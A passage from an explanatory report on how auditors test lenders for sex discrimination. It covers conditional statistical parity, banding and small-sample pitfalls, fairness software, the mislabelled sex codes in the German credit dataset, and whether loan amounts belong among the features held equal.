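| 2,500 to 5,000 | 100 | 60 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 60% |
| Merged band | 400 | 300 | 400 | 260 | 75% | 65% |

An auditor who uses a single band up to 5,000 euros finds a gap of 10 points, though the lender treats men and women alike. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, here within a stratum. A significance test doesn't prevent this error, because it accounts only for chance. The chi-squared statistic for the merged band is 9.5, well above the 3.8 needed to reject parity with one class.

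Merging can also hide a real gap. If the lender's approval rate were 10 points lower for men than for women in each band, at 70% and 50%, it would approve 260 of the 400 men, or 65%. Women would also have a 65% approval rate in the merged band, so the auditor would see no gap.

Splitting at 2,500 euros solves the problem here because the approval rate is constant on either side. In real records, the rate may change throughout a band. An auditor can check for this by using narrower bands and seeing whether the measured gap changes. An auditor who tries many splits should report all the results, because it is easy to pick the bands that give the preferred answer.

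### Strata too small to test

Finer bands soon leave too few people in each stratum. Four features with five bands each create 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 strata, or 1,250 cells when the auditor counts women and men separately. The German data contain 310 women, so at least 315 of the 625 strata would have no women to compare with the men.

Tests have little statistical power in strata with only a few applicants of each sex. A stratum needs about 360 men and 360 women for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 70% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The chi-squared approximation also becomes unreliable when expected counts are very low.

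Testing every stratum separately risks finding bias where there is none. If a lender meets the criterion in 100 strata and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about five will appear biased by chance. Wachter and colleagues warn that searching all combinations of attributes would often make an unbiased system appear biased somewhere. A single test over all strata avoids this problem, as does a stricter significance level for each stratum.

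Even two legitimate features can leave too few records in some cells. Fairlearn's *Metrics with Multiple Features*, a tutorial for an open-source Python library, treats an applicant's credit score and requested loan size as legitimate. It uses three score bands and two loan sizes, and compares six groups formed by race and sex, which makes 36 cells. Some are empty, and the tutorial reports "significant issues with under-populated intersections". The data are census records with invented loan features, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but not any lender's behaviour.

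### Comparing whole distributions and nearby applicants

A distance-based measure compares the whole distribution of scores in two groups, not just their approval rates. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness* uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in scores that would turn one distribution into the other. Suppose all men in a stratum score 0.90, while half the women score 0.85 and half score 0.95. The averages are equal, but a lender with a threshold of 0.90 approves all the men and half the women. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05, because every woman's score would have to move by that much to match the men's.

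The auditor computes this distance in each stratum and then averages the results. For yes-or-no decisions, the distance is the size of the gap in approval rates. Distances are never negative, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, even when they arise by chance. If a lender approves people at random with a probability of 50%, and each stratum contains 10 men and 10 women, the average distance will be almost 18 percentage points. An auditor therefore needs to compare the result with what chance alone would produce.

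This method does not depend on one approval threshold. However, *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness* still assumes that the legitimate features have discrete levels or that the analyst has divided them into bands.

Kernel methods replace the bands with weights that fall as applicants become less alike. To estimate women's approval rate at 2,500 euros, an analyst might give full weight to a woman who asked for that amount, half weight to one who asked for 2,750, and no weight to anyone 500 euros or more away. The analyst does the same for men, takes the difference, and repeats this at other amounts. Kernel tests of conditional independence extend the idea to several features by measuring how similar each pair of applicants is. They check whether similarity in group still goes with similarity in decision after accounting for similarity in the legitimate features.

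Weighting avoids sharp edges between bands, but the analyst still has to choose how far the weights reach. A wide reach mixes applicants who asked for very different amounts and can bring back the 10-point gap from the merged band, while a narrow reach leaves few people to compare. All such methods rely on the assumption that applicants who ask for nearly the same amount face nearly the same approval rate.

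### How small a gap counts as parity?

Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates, but rates in real records are almost never exactly equal. A significance test can show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large enough to matter. For example, rates of 70% and 69% differ significantly in a stratum with 20,000 men and 20,000 women, while rates of 70% and 60% do not in a stratum with 100 of each.

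An auditor can address both questions by setting a tolerance in advance and calculating a 95% confidence interval for the gap. With a tolerance of 5 points, the large lender's interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points, so its gap is real but acceptable. The small lender's interval runs from about −3 to 23 points, so its gap may or may not be acceptable. If the auditor requires the whole interval to fall within the tolerance, a lender cannot pass just because it has few applicants.

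Statistics cannot determine how large a disparity is acceptable. Wachter and colleagues report that European non-discrimination law deliberately avoids fixed thresholds, and they designed their measure to show the size of a disparity without setting a pass mark.

### When the protected attribute is missing

A lender that leaves sex or race out of its model may still need to know it for the audit. If the records don't contain it, an auditor may have to guess it from names and addresses, and wrong guesses usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, the lender approves 70% of the men and 60% of the women, and the auditor misclassifies a random 10% of each group. The approval rate is then 69% for people labelled as men and 61% for people labelled as women, so the measured gap is 8 points instead of 10.

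The effect is stronger for smaller groups. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and the same error rate applies, half of the people the auditor assigns to it belong to the majority, and a 10-point gap is measured as about 5 points. When the errors are related to the lender's decisions, the measured gap can be too large or too small. This can happen if the auditor infers race from a neighbourhood where the lender approves few loans. The auditor can avoid guessing by using only applicants who state their race, but they may differ from those who don't.

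### What the software computes

Fairlearn calls the features in L "control features". Its main tool for comparing groups, MetricFrame, uses none by default, so a user who does not specify any gets the raw gap. *Intersecting Groups* explains that, with control features, MetricFrame reports a separate result for each stratum and does not average them. It recommends showing the number of people in each cell and urges "particular caution" with features such as income, which may reflect historic discrimination. Confidence intervals are optional.

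Deepchecks, another testing library, has a check called *PerformanceBias* that splits a numerical control feature into at most 10 bands by default. It compares model performance scores, and its default minimum subgroup size is five people. In an audit of approval rates, one decision in a group of five would change the group's rate by 20 percentage points.

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a service for checking machine-learning models, computes the CDD average and requires the user to name a feature to condition on. Amazon's published code creates one stratum for each distinct value of that feature. When a stratum contains no refusals, the code sets the group's share of refusals to zero. If the lender approves all 50 men and all 50 women in a stratum, women's share of approvals is 0.5, and the code records a disparity of −0.5 in their favour.

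Exact loan amounts make this worse. If all 800 applicants in the banding example asked for different sums, every stratum would contain one person, and the code would return −0.15 for women and −0.25 for men. Negative values mean that a group is favoured, so the lender would appear to favour each sex over the other. The user has to group the amounts into bands first and check for strata where the lender made the same decision for everyone.

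AWS closed Clarify to new customers in the summer of 2026 (its documentation gives the date as both 30 June and 30 July). For those who need a replacement, AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends computing the metrics from the published formulas. That is risky for CDD because the printed formula, read literally, leaves out the applicants' sex. It divides each stratum's refusals and approvals by the totals for the whole data set. For the biased lender, this gives 0.31 for large loans and −0.31 for small ones, an average of zero. Amazon's code instead divides the women's refusals and approvals in each stratum by that stratum's totals, which gives the 0.089 calculated above.

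AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, also has a function named "conditional demographic disparity", but it has no separate input for legitimate features and averages the disparities of the protected groups. For the biased lender, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it would average 0.262 and −0.262 and return zero.

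## What does the German credit example show?

*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) illustrates 20 definitions of fairness with the same data on German consumer loans. The paper's model fails statistical parity but passes conditional statistical parity, so the example appears to show that legitimate features explain the gap between men and women.

### The model and its results

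The German credit dataset contains 1,000 loans. It lists 20 features for each, including the credit amount, the purpose of the loan and the borrower's age, and records whether the borrower turned out to be a good or bad risk. Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression to predict that outcome. They split the records into ten parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. A prediction of "good" counts as an approval.

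One of the features combines sex with marital status. No record is labelled "single woman", so Verma and Rubin left out the single men and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. By the dataset's labels, this leaves 142 men (50 divorced or separated, 92 married or widowed) and 310 women. The 548 single men they left out make up more than half of the records and are the group that the model's weights favour most.

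| Applicants compared | Men approved | Women approved | Verma and Rubin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | 75% | Fails |
| Alike in credit amount, credit history, employment and age | 46% | 49% | Passes |
| Good risks only | 86% | 86% | Passes |
| Bad risks only | 70% | 55% | Fails |

The second row is the test of conditional statistical parity. Women are now slightly ahead, and Verma and Rubin call the difference minor "for practical purposes". They set no tolerance in advance and report no significance test, so no stated rule explains why a 3-point gap passes and a 6-point gap fails. With 142 men and 310 women, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gap runs from −2 to 14 points, so the model's failure on statistical parity could be due to chance.

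The last two rows show where the raw gap comes from. About 5 of the 6 points arise because the model approves a larger share of the men who turned out to be bad risks than of the women who did. It approves good risks of both sexes at the same rate, and the shares of good risks are similar, at 68% of the men and 65% of the women. (Verma and Rubin's conference slides give 72% for men, which is the figure for all 690 men in the data.)

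A model can pass conditional statistical parity and still use sex directly. Verma and Rubin's model passes, but they kept sex among its inputs. In another test, they made a copy of each test applicant with only the sex changed, and the model's decision changed in 8.8% of cases.

When the researchers retrained the model without sex as a feature, no decisions changed, and they concluded that no other feature was acting as a proxy. That doesn't follow, because a model without access to sex passes this test however many proxies it uses.

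### How many people are behind the 46% and 49%?

Verma and Rubin don't explain how they calculated these two rates. They don't give the values at which they fixed the four features, the bands they used for amounts and ages, or the number of applicants they compared. Their slides don't include the result.

The number can't have been large if they matched applicants at all closely. Credit history and employment have five categories each. With three bands each for amount and age, there are 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 strata for 142 men, so at least 83 strata contain no men. With two bands each, there are 100 strata, with an average of 1.4 men and 3.1 women. Matching on the exact amount is impractical, since only two amounts occur more than once among the first 99 records in the file.

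An earlier analysis of the same data, Al-Aradi's *Credit Scoring via Logistic Regression* (2014), had this problem even with much coarser groups. It reduced credit history to good or bad, loan purpose to three types and loan duration to three bands, but only 54% of the resulting combinations of features had five or more records.

The two rates are also puzzlingly low. The women's rates across the strata, weighted by the number of women in each, must average to their overall rate of 75%. Weighting each stratum by its total number of men and women could lower this average, but not to 49%, because the 310 women alone contribute 310 × 0.75 / 452, or 51%.

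Both rates are even below the model's approval rates for actual bad risks, which are 70% for men and 55% for women. The 46% and 49% must therefore describe, or give heavy weight to, applicants whom the model considers unusually risky. There are several possible explanations:

- The rates may come from one stratum, such as people with large loans and a poor credit history.
- They may be simple averages in which a stratum with two risky applicants counts as much as one with 30 safe ones.
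- They may cover only the few strata that contain both sexes.
- They may contain a mistake.

None of the first three would establish that the model has equal approval rates in every stratum, as the criterion requires.

The 3-point difference is also too imprecise to support a conclusion. Even if the comparison included all 142 men and 310 women, the 95% interval for women's lead would run from about −7 to 13 points. One test part contains only about 14 of the men and 31 of the women. The interval would then run from −28 to 34 points, and the comparison could miss even a severe bias.

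### Doubts about the four features

Verma and Rubin offer the four features as "possible" legitimate factors and do not argue for them. Age is an odd choice because it is often a protected attribute, and United States credit law restricts its use. AIF360's loader for this dataset treats sex and age as protected by default and counts people under 25 as the disadvantaged age group. If a model gives young applicants lower scores and the women are younger on average than the men, comparing men and women of the same age hides the effect on women.

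Verma and Rubin change how they classify employment and credit amount within the paper. To illustrate further definitions, they draw a diagram of how sex might influence the model's decision through other features. They assume that length of employment is a proxy for sex, although employment is on their list of legitimate factors. They call credit amount a resolving attribute, meaning that sex influences it in a way that does not count as discrimination.

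A few paragraphs later, they use the same diagram to illustrate fair inference, a definition that sorts the paths from sex to the decision into legitimate and illegitimate. They now treat the path through employment as legitimate and the path through credit amount as illegitimate. They give no reason for the change.

These assumptions were made to illustrate the definitions, so the contradiction doesn't affect the definitions, only the result for conditional statistical parity. If the path through credit amount is illegitimate, credit amount does not belong in the conditioning set, and the 46% and 49% would need to be recalculated without it.

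### The "men" were mostly women

The most serious problem is the data. The original dataset's coding information contains "severe errors", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report, *South German Credit Data*, that corrected the dataset with the help of older German sources. The repository, from which most researchers download the data, now also offers her version.

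Szepannek and Lübke (2021) report in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* that 11 of the 20 features needed correction. For example, the labels for foreign workers were swapped, so 96% of borrowers appeared to be foreign when the true figure was under 4%.

The labels for sex and marital status were wrong too. The code table that accompanies the corrected data changes three of the four categories in use:

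| Code | Records | Original label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married women | Women who are not single, or single men |
| 3 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women |

Code 2 covers both women and men, and the record contains nothing to distinguish them, so the sex of 310 of the 1,000 borrowers cannot be recovered.

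Verma and Rubin's comparison doesn't show how the model treats men and women, because both of their groups mix the sexes. Their "women" are the people with code 2, which covers men and women in unknown proportions. Their sample applicant Alice, a 22-year-old "married female" who borrows 1,567 marks for a television, may therefore have been a single man. Of the 142 people with codes 1 and 4, whom they count as "men", 92 were single women.

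The ages in the file fit the corrected labels much better than the original ones. Among the first 99 records, the 61 people originally labelled single men have an average age of 42, while the eight originally labelled married or widowed men have an average age of 28.

Credit history, another of the four features that Verma and Rubin held equal, also had the wrong labels. In 2014 Al-Aradi noticed that borrowers with a "critical" history seemed to have more than five times the odds of being creditworthy of those who had repaid all their loans. He suggested that the bank's choice of borrowers was biased or that the labels were incorrect. The labels were incorrect, as the borrowers in the "critical" category had repaid all their credits at the bank.

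This error does not change which applicants match, because people with the same code still share a stratum. But anyone who used the original labels to judge whether credit history was a fair reason for refusing a loan would have had the categories mixed up.

### What the data would not show even with correct labels

An unknown transformation has changed the credit amounts but preserved their order. An auditor can still separate larger loans from smaller ones, but cannot tell whether two loans differed by 100 marks or by 1,000. That makes it hard to judge whether a band of amounts is narrow enough.

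The loans date from 1973 to 1975, though Verma and Rubin's slides give 1994, the year the archive received the data. Even a sound finding would describe only lending at one bank in southern Germany half a century ago.

Bad loans also make up 30% of the sample, far above the real figure of around 5% that Szepannek and Lübke report from the original sources. This widens the raw gap, which comes mainly from the bad risks. If 5% of each group were bad risks and the model kept the approval rates in the first table, it would approve 85.2% of the "men" and 84.5% of the "women", and the gap would shrink from 6 points to less than 1.

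Most importantly, the data contain no refusals, because everyone in the sample had received a loan, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The "approval rates" are predictions from a model that Verma and Rubin built and the bank never used. Even if the records stated every borrower's sex correctly, they could not show whether the bank had turned down women it would have approved had they been men.

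### Use of the uncorrected data in 2025 and 2026

Fabris and colleagues looked at 558 articles on fairness in machine learning from 2014 to June 2021 and found the German dataset in 35, making it the third most popular. They advise readers to consider experiments that extract sex from it "noisy at best". *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), published two years after the correction, reports that all the studies it covers use sex as the protected attribute. The chi-squared test by Hurlin and colleagues, described in the previous section, has the same problem when applied to the German data.

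The practice has continued. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) cites the 1994 version, lists gender and age as sensitive attributes, and describes the dataset as popular among fairness researchers as "a reliable benchmark". *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which studies trade-offs between a lender's interests and fairness to applicants, also uses the 1994 version, with gender as the sensitive attribute. These examples show that the correction has not reached everyone, but two papers are too few to estimate what share of recent work still relies on the old labels.

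Standard software makes the error easy to repeat. AIF360's loader creates a column for sex from the old codes, and so does the R package fairml, whose version of the data appears in R Documentation's *German Credit Data*. In August 2026 the archive's page for the original dataset, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), still listed the old labels for sex and marital status.

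Researchers can still use the data in other ways. Szepannek and Lübke dropped the variable for sex and marital status and added an artificial gender, constructed from the status of each borrower's checking account. This let them control how strongly gender was related to risk and test a method for removing the resulting unfairness. Their results are about the method, not about real women and men. The corrected data still include age, though not sex, so researchers can also practise comparing age groups.

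Verma and Rubin's example can still illustrate the arithmetic of comparing two groups, first overall and then among similar applicants, and how the verdict on a model can depend on the comparison chosen. It is not evidence about sex discrimination in lending, in Germany or anywhere else.

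## Does credit amount belong to the applicant or to the lender's decision?

Verma and Rubin held credit amount equal when they compared men and women, but their data records the amount the bank lent, which may differ from what the borrower requested. Unlike a requested amount, which comes from the applicant, the amount granted is part of the lender's decision, so holding it equal can remove the difference an auditor is looking for.

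### Why amount looks like a fair reason

A larger loan exposes the lender to a larger loss. If 5% of borrowers default and the lender recovers nothing from them, it can expect to lose 500 euros on a loan of 10,000 and 300 euros on a loan of 6,000.

The larger loss from a default does not by itself justify a stricter rule for large loans, because large loans also earn more interest. If a loan is ten times as large, the gain from repayment and the loss from default both grow tenfold, so the lender's break-even threshold stays the same. A lender with little capital might still want to avoid a few big losses. Without that reason, a lender needs evidence that people are less likely to repay larger loans to justify a stricter rule.

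That is plausible, because repaying a larger loan takes more of the borrower's income. Over 24 months without interest, a loan of 10,000 euros costs 417 euros a month and a loan of 6,000 costs 250. For somebody who takes home 2,000 euros a month, those payments are 21% and 12.5% of their pay.

The other argument is that applicants usually choose how much to ask for. If one person wants a more expensive car than another, and the lender treats all requests of the same size alike, it seems reasonable to attribute the different results to the applicants' choices. This argument applies only to the requested amount.

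### When the lender cuts the loan

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same finances each ask for 10,000 euros. The lender approves 70% of each group but lends the approved men the full sum and the approved women only 6,000.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Requested amount | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 70% |
| Granted amount, if approved | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Average granted per applicant, counting refusals as zero | 7,000 | 4,200 |

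The lender satisfies statistical parity, and also conditional statistical parity with the requested amount as L, so an auditor who looks only at approval rates will find nothing wrong.

The auditor cannot compare approval rates among people with the same granted amount, because the 600 people whom the lender refused have no granted amount. The auditor could compare the borrowers' interest rates instead, but everyone who received 10,000 is a man and everyone who received 6,000 is a woman, so neither amount allows a comparison between men and women.

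The lender also has 200 male borrowers with weaker finances who asked for 6,000 euros and got it. It charges 7% interest on loans of 10,000 and 9% on loans of 6,000. Among people who borrowed 6,000, women and men pay the same rate, so the auditor sees no gap. But the women's finances match those of the men who borrowed 10,000. The lender gave the women less money at a higher rate than those men, and the auditor missed this by comparing the women with weaker applicants.

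The law may not count the cut as a refusal either. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under this regulation, refusing to lend substantially the amount requested is an "adverse action", unless the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it. If all 700 women accept the 6,000 euros, the lender has taken no adverse action against any of them.

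For some products, the applicant doesn't request an amount. A card issuer usually sets the credit limit itself, and complaints about unequal limits led to the Apple Card inquiry.

### Loan size relative to income

Lenders often look at the ratio of the loan to the borrower's annual income, which measures affordability better than the amount alone. A 10,000-euro loan is a third of a 30,000-euro income but a sixth of a 60,000-euro income.

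An auditor who calculates the loan-to-income ratio from the granted amount can miss a cut in the loan. If the women in the example earn 30,000 a year, their loans of 6,000 give a ratio of 0.2, the same as for a man who earns 50,000 and borrows 10,000. With the requested amount, the women's ratio is 0.33.

Even when it is calculated from the requested amount, the ratio of credit to income reflects differences in pay. Suppose a woman earns 24,000 and a man earns 30,000, and both ask for 10,000. Their ratios are 0.42 and 0.33, so a lender with a limit of 0.4 refuses her and approves him. An auditor who holds the ratio equal compares her only with men who are also over the limit and also refused, and so finds no gap.

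A lender has a reason to limit loans relative to income, since a woman who earns less than a man would have more trouble repaying the same amount. But if she earns less because her employer discriminates against women, the limit passes that discrimination on. An auditor can show the limit's effect by reporting the gap between men and women twice, once with only the requested amount held equal and once with the ratio of loan to income held equal too.

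### When applicants ask for less than they need

The requested amount isn't always a free choice. A woman who needs 10,000 euros may ask for 6,000 because she expects the lender to refuse a larger loan. If the lender then grants 6,000, the request and the grant match, and the records don't show that she needed more. The same thing can happen if the lender's staff suggest a lower sum before she applies.

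Women may also hold back from applying. Banque de France (2026) reports that women who lead businesses in France apply for credit less often than men who do, and that neither business size nor sector explains the difference. So the groups can differ before any lender makes a decision, though this doesn't show that women who do apply ask for too little.

Unadjusted average loan sizes cannot settle the question, because they reflect both what applicants ask for and what lenders do. Siegrist (2025), in *What does new research say about improving access to finance*, reports that women's loans are one third smaller on average. She lists lower confidence in applying as a possible barrier, along with collateral requirements and subjective credit assessments.

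Comparing applicants who requested the same amount can therefore show whether the lender treats them alike, but not whether they would have requested the same amount if they had expected the same treatment.

### Measuring loan terms as an outcome

If the lender sets the loan terms, an auditor can compare the terms themselves. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*. They object that many, if not most, fairness studies list loan terms among the applicant's features, which hides the fact that lenders control them.

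Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four parts:

- S is the protected attribute, here sex.
- X is the applicant's features, such as income, savings and employment.
- Z is the loan terms, such as amount and duration.
- Y is the outcome, such as repayment.

Sex can affect the loan terms directly (S → Z) or through the applicant's features (S → X → Z). The terms can then affect repayment (Z → Y). For a woman, the two main measures are

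total disparity = Z(man, X(man)) − Z(woman, X(woman))

direct disparity = Z(man, X(woman)) − Z(woman, X(woman)).

For a female applicant, X(man) stands for the features she would have had as a man, and X(woman) for her actual features. Suppose she earns 2,400 euros a month and receives a loan of 8,000. The model predicts that as a man she would have earned 3,000 and received 10,000, but that a man with her actual income would have received 8,500. The total disparity is 2,000 euros and the direct disparity is 500.

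The total disparity resembles a raw gap, and the direct disparity resembles a conditional gap with all of X held equal. Both measure differences in loan size rather than approval rate.

To estimate what would have happened, Majumdar and colleagues train a neural network that converts each record into a set of independent random values and back. They keep a woman's random values, switch her sex and convert the result back into features and loan terms. For the direct disparity, they also fix her features at their actual values. They then apply the new loan terms to the original applicant and check whether the predicted outcome changes.

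The table gives the median change if women had received the terms the model predicts for men:

| Data | Loan term | Total disparity | Direct disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages, 2017 | Amount | +$29,460 | +$6,650 |
| Texas mortgages, 2017 | Amount | +$19,430 | +$2,670 |
| Home Credit consumer loans | Amount | +7,886 rupees | −817 rupees |
| Home Credit consumer loans | Regular instalment | +1,008 rupees | +716 rupees |
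| German consumer loans | Amount | +253 marks | +165 marks |
| German consumer loans | Duration | +1.3 months | +0.5 months |

The direct disparity is 23% of the total in New York and 14% in Texas, so most of the gap in mortgage amounts comes through the applicants' recorded features. The outcome in the mortgage data is whether an applicant accepted the approved loan, and changing the terms barely affects it. With men's terms, 2% of the New York women who had turned down their loans would have accepted them, and 0.4% of those who had accepted would have turned them down.

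The paper's text and table are inconsistent on the direct disparity at Home Credit. According to the text, women receive smaller loans and pay higher instalments. In the table, treating women as men with the same features would lower their loans and raise their instalments, so women currently receive slightly larger loans and pay lower instalments.

### Did the lender really choose the amount?

These figures measure the lender's treatment of women only if the lender sets the amount, which is doubtful for mortgages. A buyer chooses a home and decides how much of their savings to put towards it, and the loan covers the rest, up to the lender's limit.

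Suppose a woman buys a home for $300,000, a man buys one for $330,000, and each makes a $60,000 down payment. Even though the lender approves both requests in full, his loan is $30,000 larger than hers, which is about the size of the total disparity in New York.

The direct disparity avoids this problem only if X covers everything that affects the amount. Majumdar and colleagues assume no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor distorts the relationships in the graph. They take the viewpoint of a lender that has every feature it used, but test the method on public data. The public mortgage records for 2017 omit the home's price and the borrower's credit score, so the direct disparity of $6,650 could arise because women bought cheaper homes than men with the same recorded features.

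The Home Credit data allow a partial check, because X includes the price of the goods the customer is buying. When this price and the other features are held equal, the gap in loan amounts reverses slightly. This suggests that much of the total disparity comes from what customers buy. But the features the researchers selected do not include the customer's income in rupees. The direct disparity in instalments could therefore reflect women's lower incomes rather than a decision based on sex.

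The mortgage analysis also excludes rejected applications, so it does not measure bias in approvals. It omits information on co-applicants as well. If couples with two incomes borrow more and tend to list the man first, this omission could make men's loans look larger.

The mortgage results therefore show that women borrow less, but not that lenders offer them less. Determining whether lenders do would require data on how much each applicant requested.

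### Is a smaller loan always worse?

A smaller loan can be easier to repay. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024) found this pattern in the German data in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, a pilot for the larger study. In their model, treating women as men raises the loan amount by 20% and the duration by 10%, and lowers the odds of repayment by 9%. For a group in which 65% repay, this would reduce the rate to about 63%. Treating men as women raises their odds of repayment by 10%.

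The pilot assumed that all effects were linear. The 2025 study dropped this assumption and found an effect in the same direction. With women's terms, 8% of the men who had defaulted would have repaid, and 1% of those who had repaid would have defaulted. Since 72% of the men in the data had repaid, the men's overall repayment rate would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points. At Home Credit, 2.3% of the men who had defaulted would have repaid, and none who had repaid would have defaulted.

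The German results can't support a claim about real women and men, because the sex labels are wrong and the amounts are altered, but they illustrate how a lender's past terms can distort its risk scores. If the lender gave men larger loans and more men defaulted as a result, a model trained on these loans may rate men as inherently riskier. Majumdar and colleagues correct for this by averaging each man's predicted risk over the terms that women received.

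They conclude that men may be the ones who suffer discrimination, since their apparently better terms make default more likely. They propose giving men the more cautious terms that women received, and calculate that this would benefit both the bank and the men. In the German data, the bank's expected loss on loans to men would fall by 19% and the men's interest costs by 21%. At Home Credit, the reductions would be 1.5% and 7%.

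These benefits are partly built into the formulas. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the amount, so lending less reduces it even if nobody becomes more likely to repay. Interest costs fall for the same reason. The calculation leaves out the interest the bank gives up and what a man loses when he needs 10,000 euros and gets 6,000. If men asked for the larger sums, it is hard to call granting those sums discrimination against men.

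### Field evidence on loan size

Agier and Szafarz (2013), in *Microfinance and Gender*, analysed 34,000 applications to a Brazilian microfinance lender, which provides small loans to people with little access to banks. As in the worked example, they found no gender bias in refusals but unequal treatment of men and women in loan size. The gap was wider for larger projects, a pattern they call a glass ceiling.

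In a related paper on the subjectivity of loan officers, Agier and Szafarz attribute the gap almost entirely to the officers, who met the applicants and made recommendations to a credit committee. In another, they report that women caused the lender smaller losses. That is weak evidence that women were safer borrowers, because a smaller loan also limits how much the lender can lose.

An experiment can rule out the possibility that women ask for less. Alibhai, Donald and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in SME Lending*, gave 77 loan officers in Turkey four fictional business applications, one high-risk and one low-risk from each sex. The two applications at each risk level were almost identical apart from the applicant's sex. The officers could distribute up to 2 million lira, then about $350,000, among the four.

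Women received about $14,000 less on average, and 35% of the officers were biased against them. The gap was smaller among officers with more experience. However, the officers were not lending real money, and they divided a fixed budget, so giving more to a man could mean giving less to a woman. Only 51% of the officers the researchers contacted took part.

*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) studies real loans. Between 2012 and 2013, a bank in Peru gave small-business owners a psychometric test of traits such as personality and integrity. Applicants who scored above a cut-off automatically received a loan offer whose size depended on their score, while loan officers assessed the others.

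Just below the cut-off, women and men were about equally likely to get an offer (around 80%). But women were 18 percentage points less likely to take out a loan, and those who did borrowed 61% less than men with similar recorded characteristics. Above the cut-off, the gap in loan size was not statistically significant, and defaults did not increase.

This is weaker evidence of bias among loan officers than it looks, because the researchers did not hold the requested amount equal. Automatic approval removed the officers' discretion over loan size, but it also based the bank's offer on the score instead of the request, so the gap could have disappeared even if it had come from women asking for less. The loan sizes also include borrowing from other lenders. In the bank's own smaller set of records, the gap was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

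Women sometimes receive larger loans than men. Bruhn, Haji and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Gender Gap in SME Finance?*, studied about 200,000 loans from BRAC Bank in Bangladesh, where the central bank subsidises lending to businesses owned by women. After adjustment for profits, assets and other business characteristics, women's loans were about 362,000 taka larger than men's, which averaged 1.27 million taka.

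The researchers controlled for the requested amount when they compared approval rates, but not when they compared loan sizes. Women may have received larger loans because they asked for more.

Fewer studies directly compare the amounts applicants request with the amounts lenders offer. IFMR LEAD's *Eligible but Excluded* (2025), a study in India, reports that several loan offers to women were for less than they had requested. Its sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

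Approval rates and loan sizes should be considered together, as an example from the United States illustrates. Garwood (2025) reports on more than 53,000 applications analysed by Biz2Credit, a small-business finance company. In 2024, 36% of applications from women-owned firms succeeded, compared with 29% from men-owned firms, but the average loan was $67,035 for women-owned firms and $80,140 for men-owned firms. If these averages cover all approved loans and refusals count as zero, women-owned firms received about $24,100 per application and men-owned firms about $23,200. The figures are not adjusted for the requested amount or the firms' finances, so they cannot establish bias in either direction.

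### When to hold amount equal

An auditor may compare groups' approval rates among applicants who requested the same amount if the lender recorded that amount before its staff could influence it, and if larger loans are harder to repay. The auditor should also report the gap in approval rates without this adjustment, in case some applicants asked for less because they expected a refusal.

The granted amount does not belong in the conditioning set. It is an outcome, and the auditor should compare it among people who made the same request:

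| Decision under examination | Hold equal | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Requested amount | Approval rates |
| Loan size | Requested amount | Granted amount divided by requested amount, counting refusals as zero |
| Interest rate | Requested amount | Rates that borrowers pay |

In the worked example, the second comparison gives 0.7 for men and 0.42 for women, and the third gives 7% for men and 9% for women. If the auditor also holds a loan-to-income ratio equal, that ratio should use the requested amount.

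These comparisons need records of both the amount applied for and the amount approved. Such records will become more common for small businesses in the United States because a revised CFPB rule requires covered lenders to report both, according to the law firm Venable's *Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule Narrowed and Delayed* (2026). Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule* gives January 2028 as the compliance date. The revision dropped interest rates from the required data, so an auditor could use the data to find that a lender cut women's loans but not that it also charged them higher rates.

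If a dataset has only one amount and nobody knows whether the applicant requested it or the lender granted it, it is safer to treat it as the granted amount and leave it out of the conditioning set. Credit amount in the German data should be left out too.

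## How much do measured gaps change with the features held equal?

An auditor's verdict may depend on which features are held equal, whether the requested amount or any other. Mortgage lending in the United States has the longest record of how much this matters. In Boston in 1990, holding applicants' finances equal cut the racial gap in refusals from 18 percentage points to about 8. In recent national data that include credit scores, only 1 to 2 points remain. However, a small conditional gap is reassuring only if the features held equal are fair reasons to refuse a loan.

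### The dispute over credit scores

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), most American mortgage lenders must report their applications and decisions, along with the applicants' race. For decades these records left out most of what lenders use to judge risk. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked local lenders for 38 more items on applications from 1990, including debts, credit history and loan size relative to home value.

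*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell, Browne and McEneaney, 1996) reported that lenders had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. A regression that held the applicants' finances equal reduced this 18-point gap to about 8 points. Critics replied that the data contained errors and that lenders knew things about the applicants that the researchers did not.

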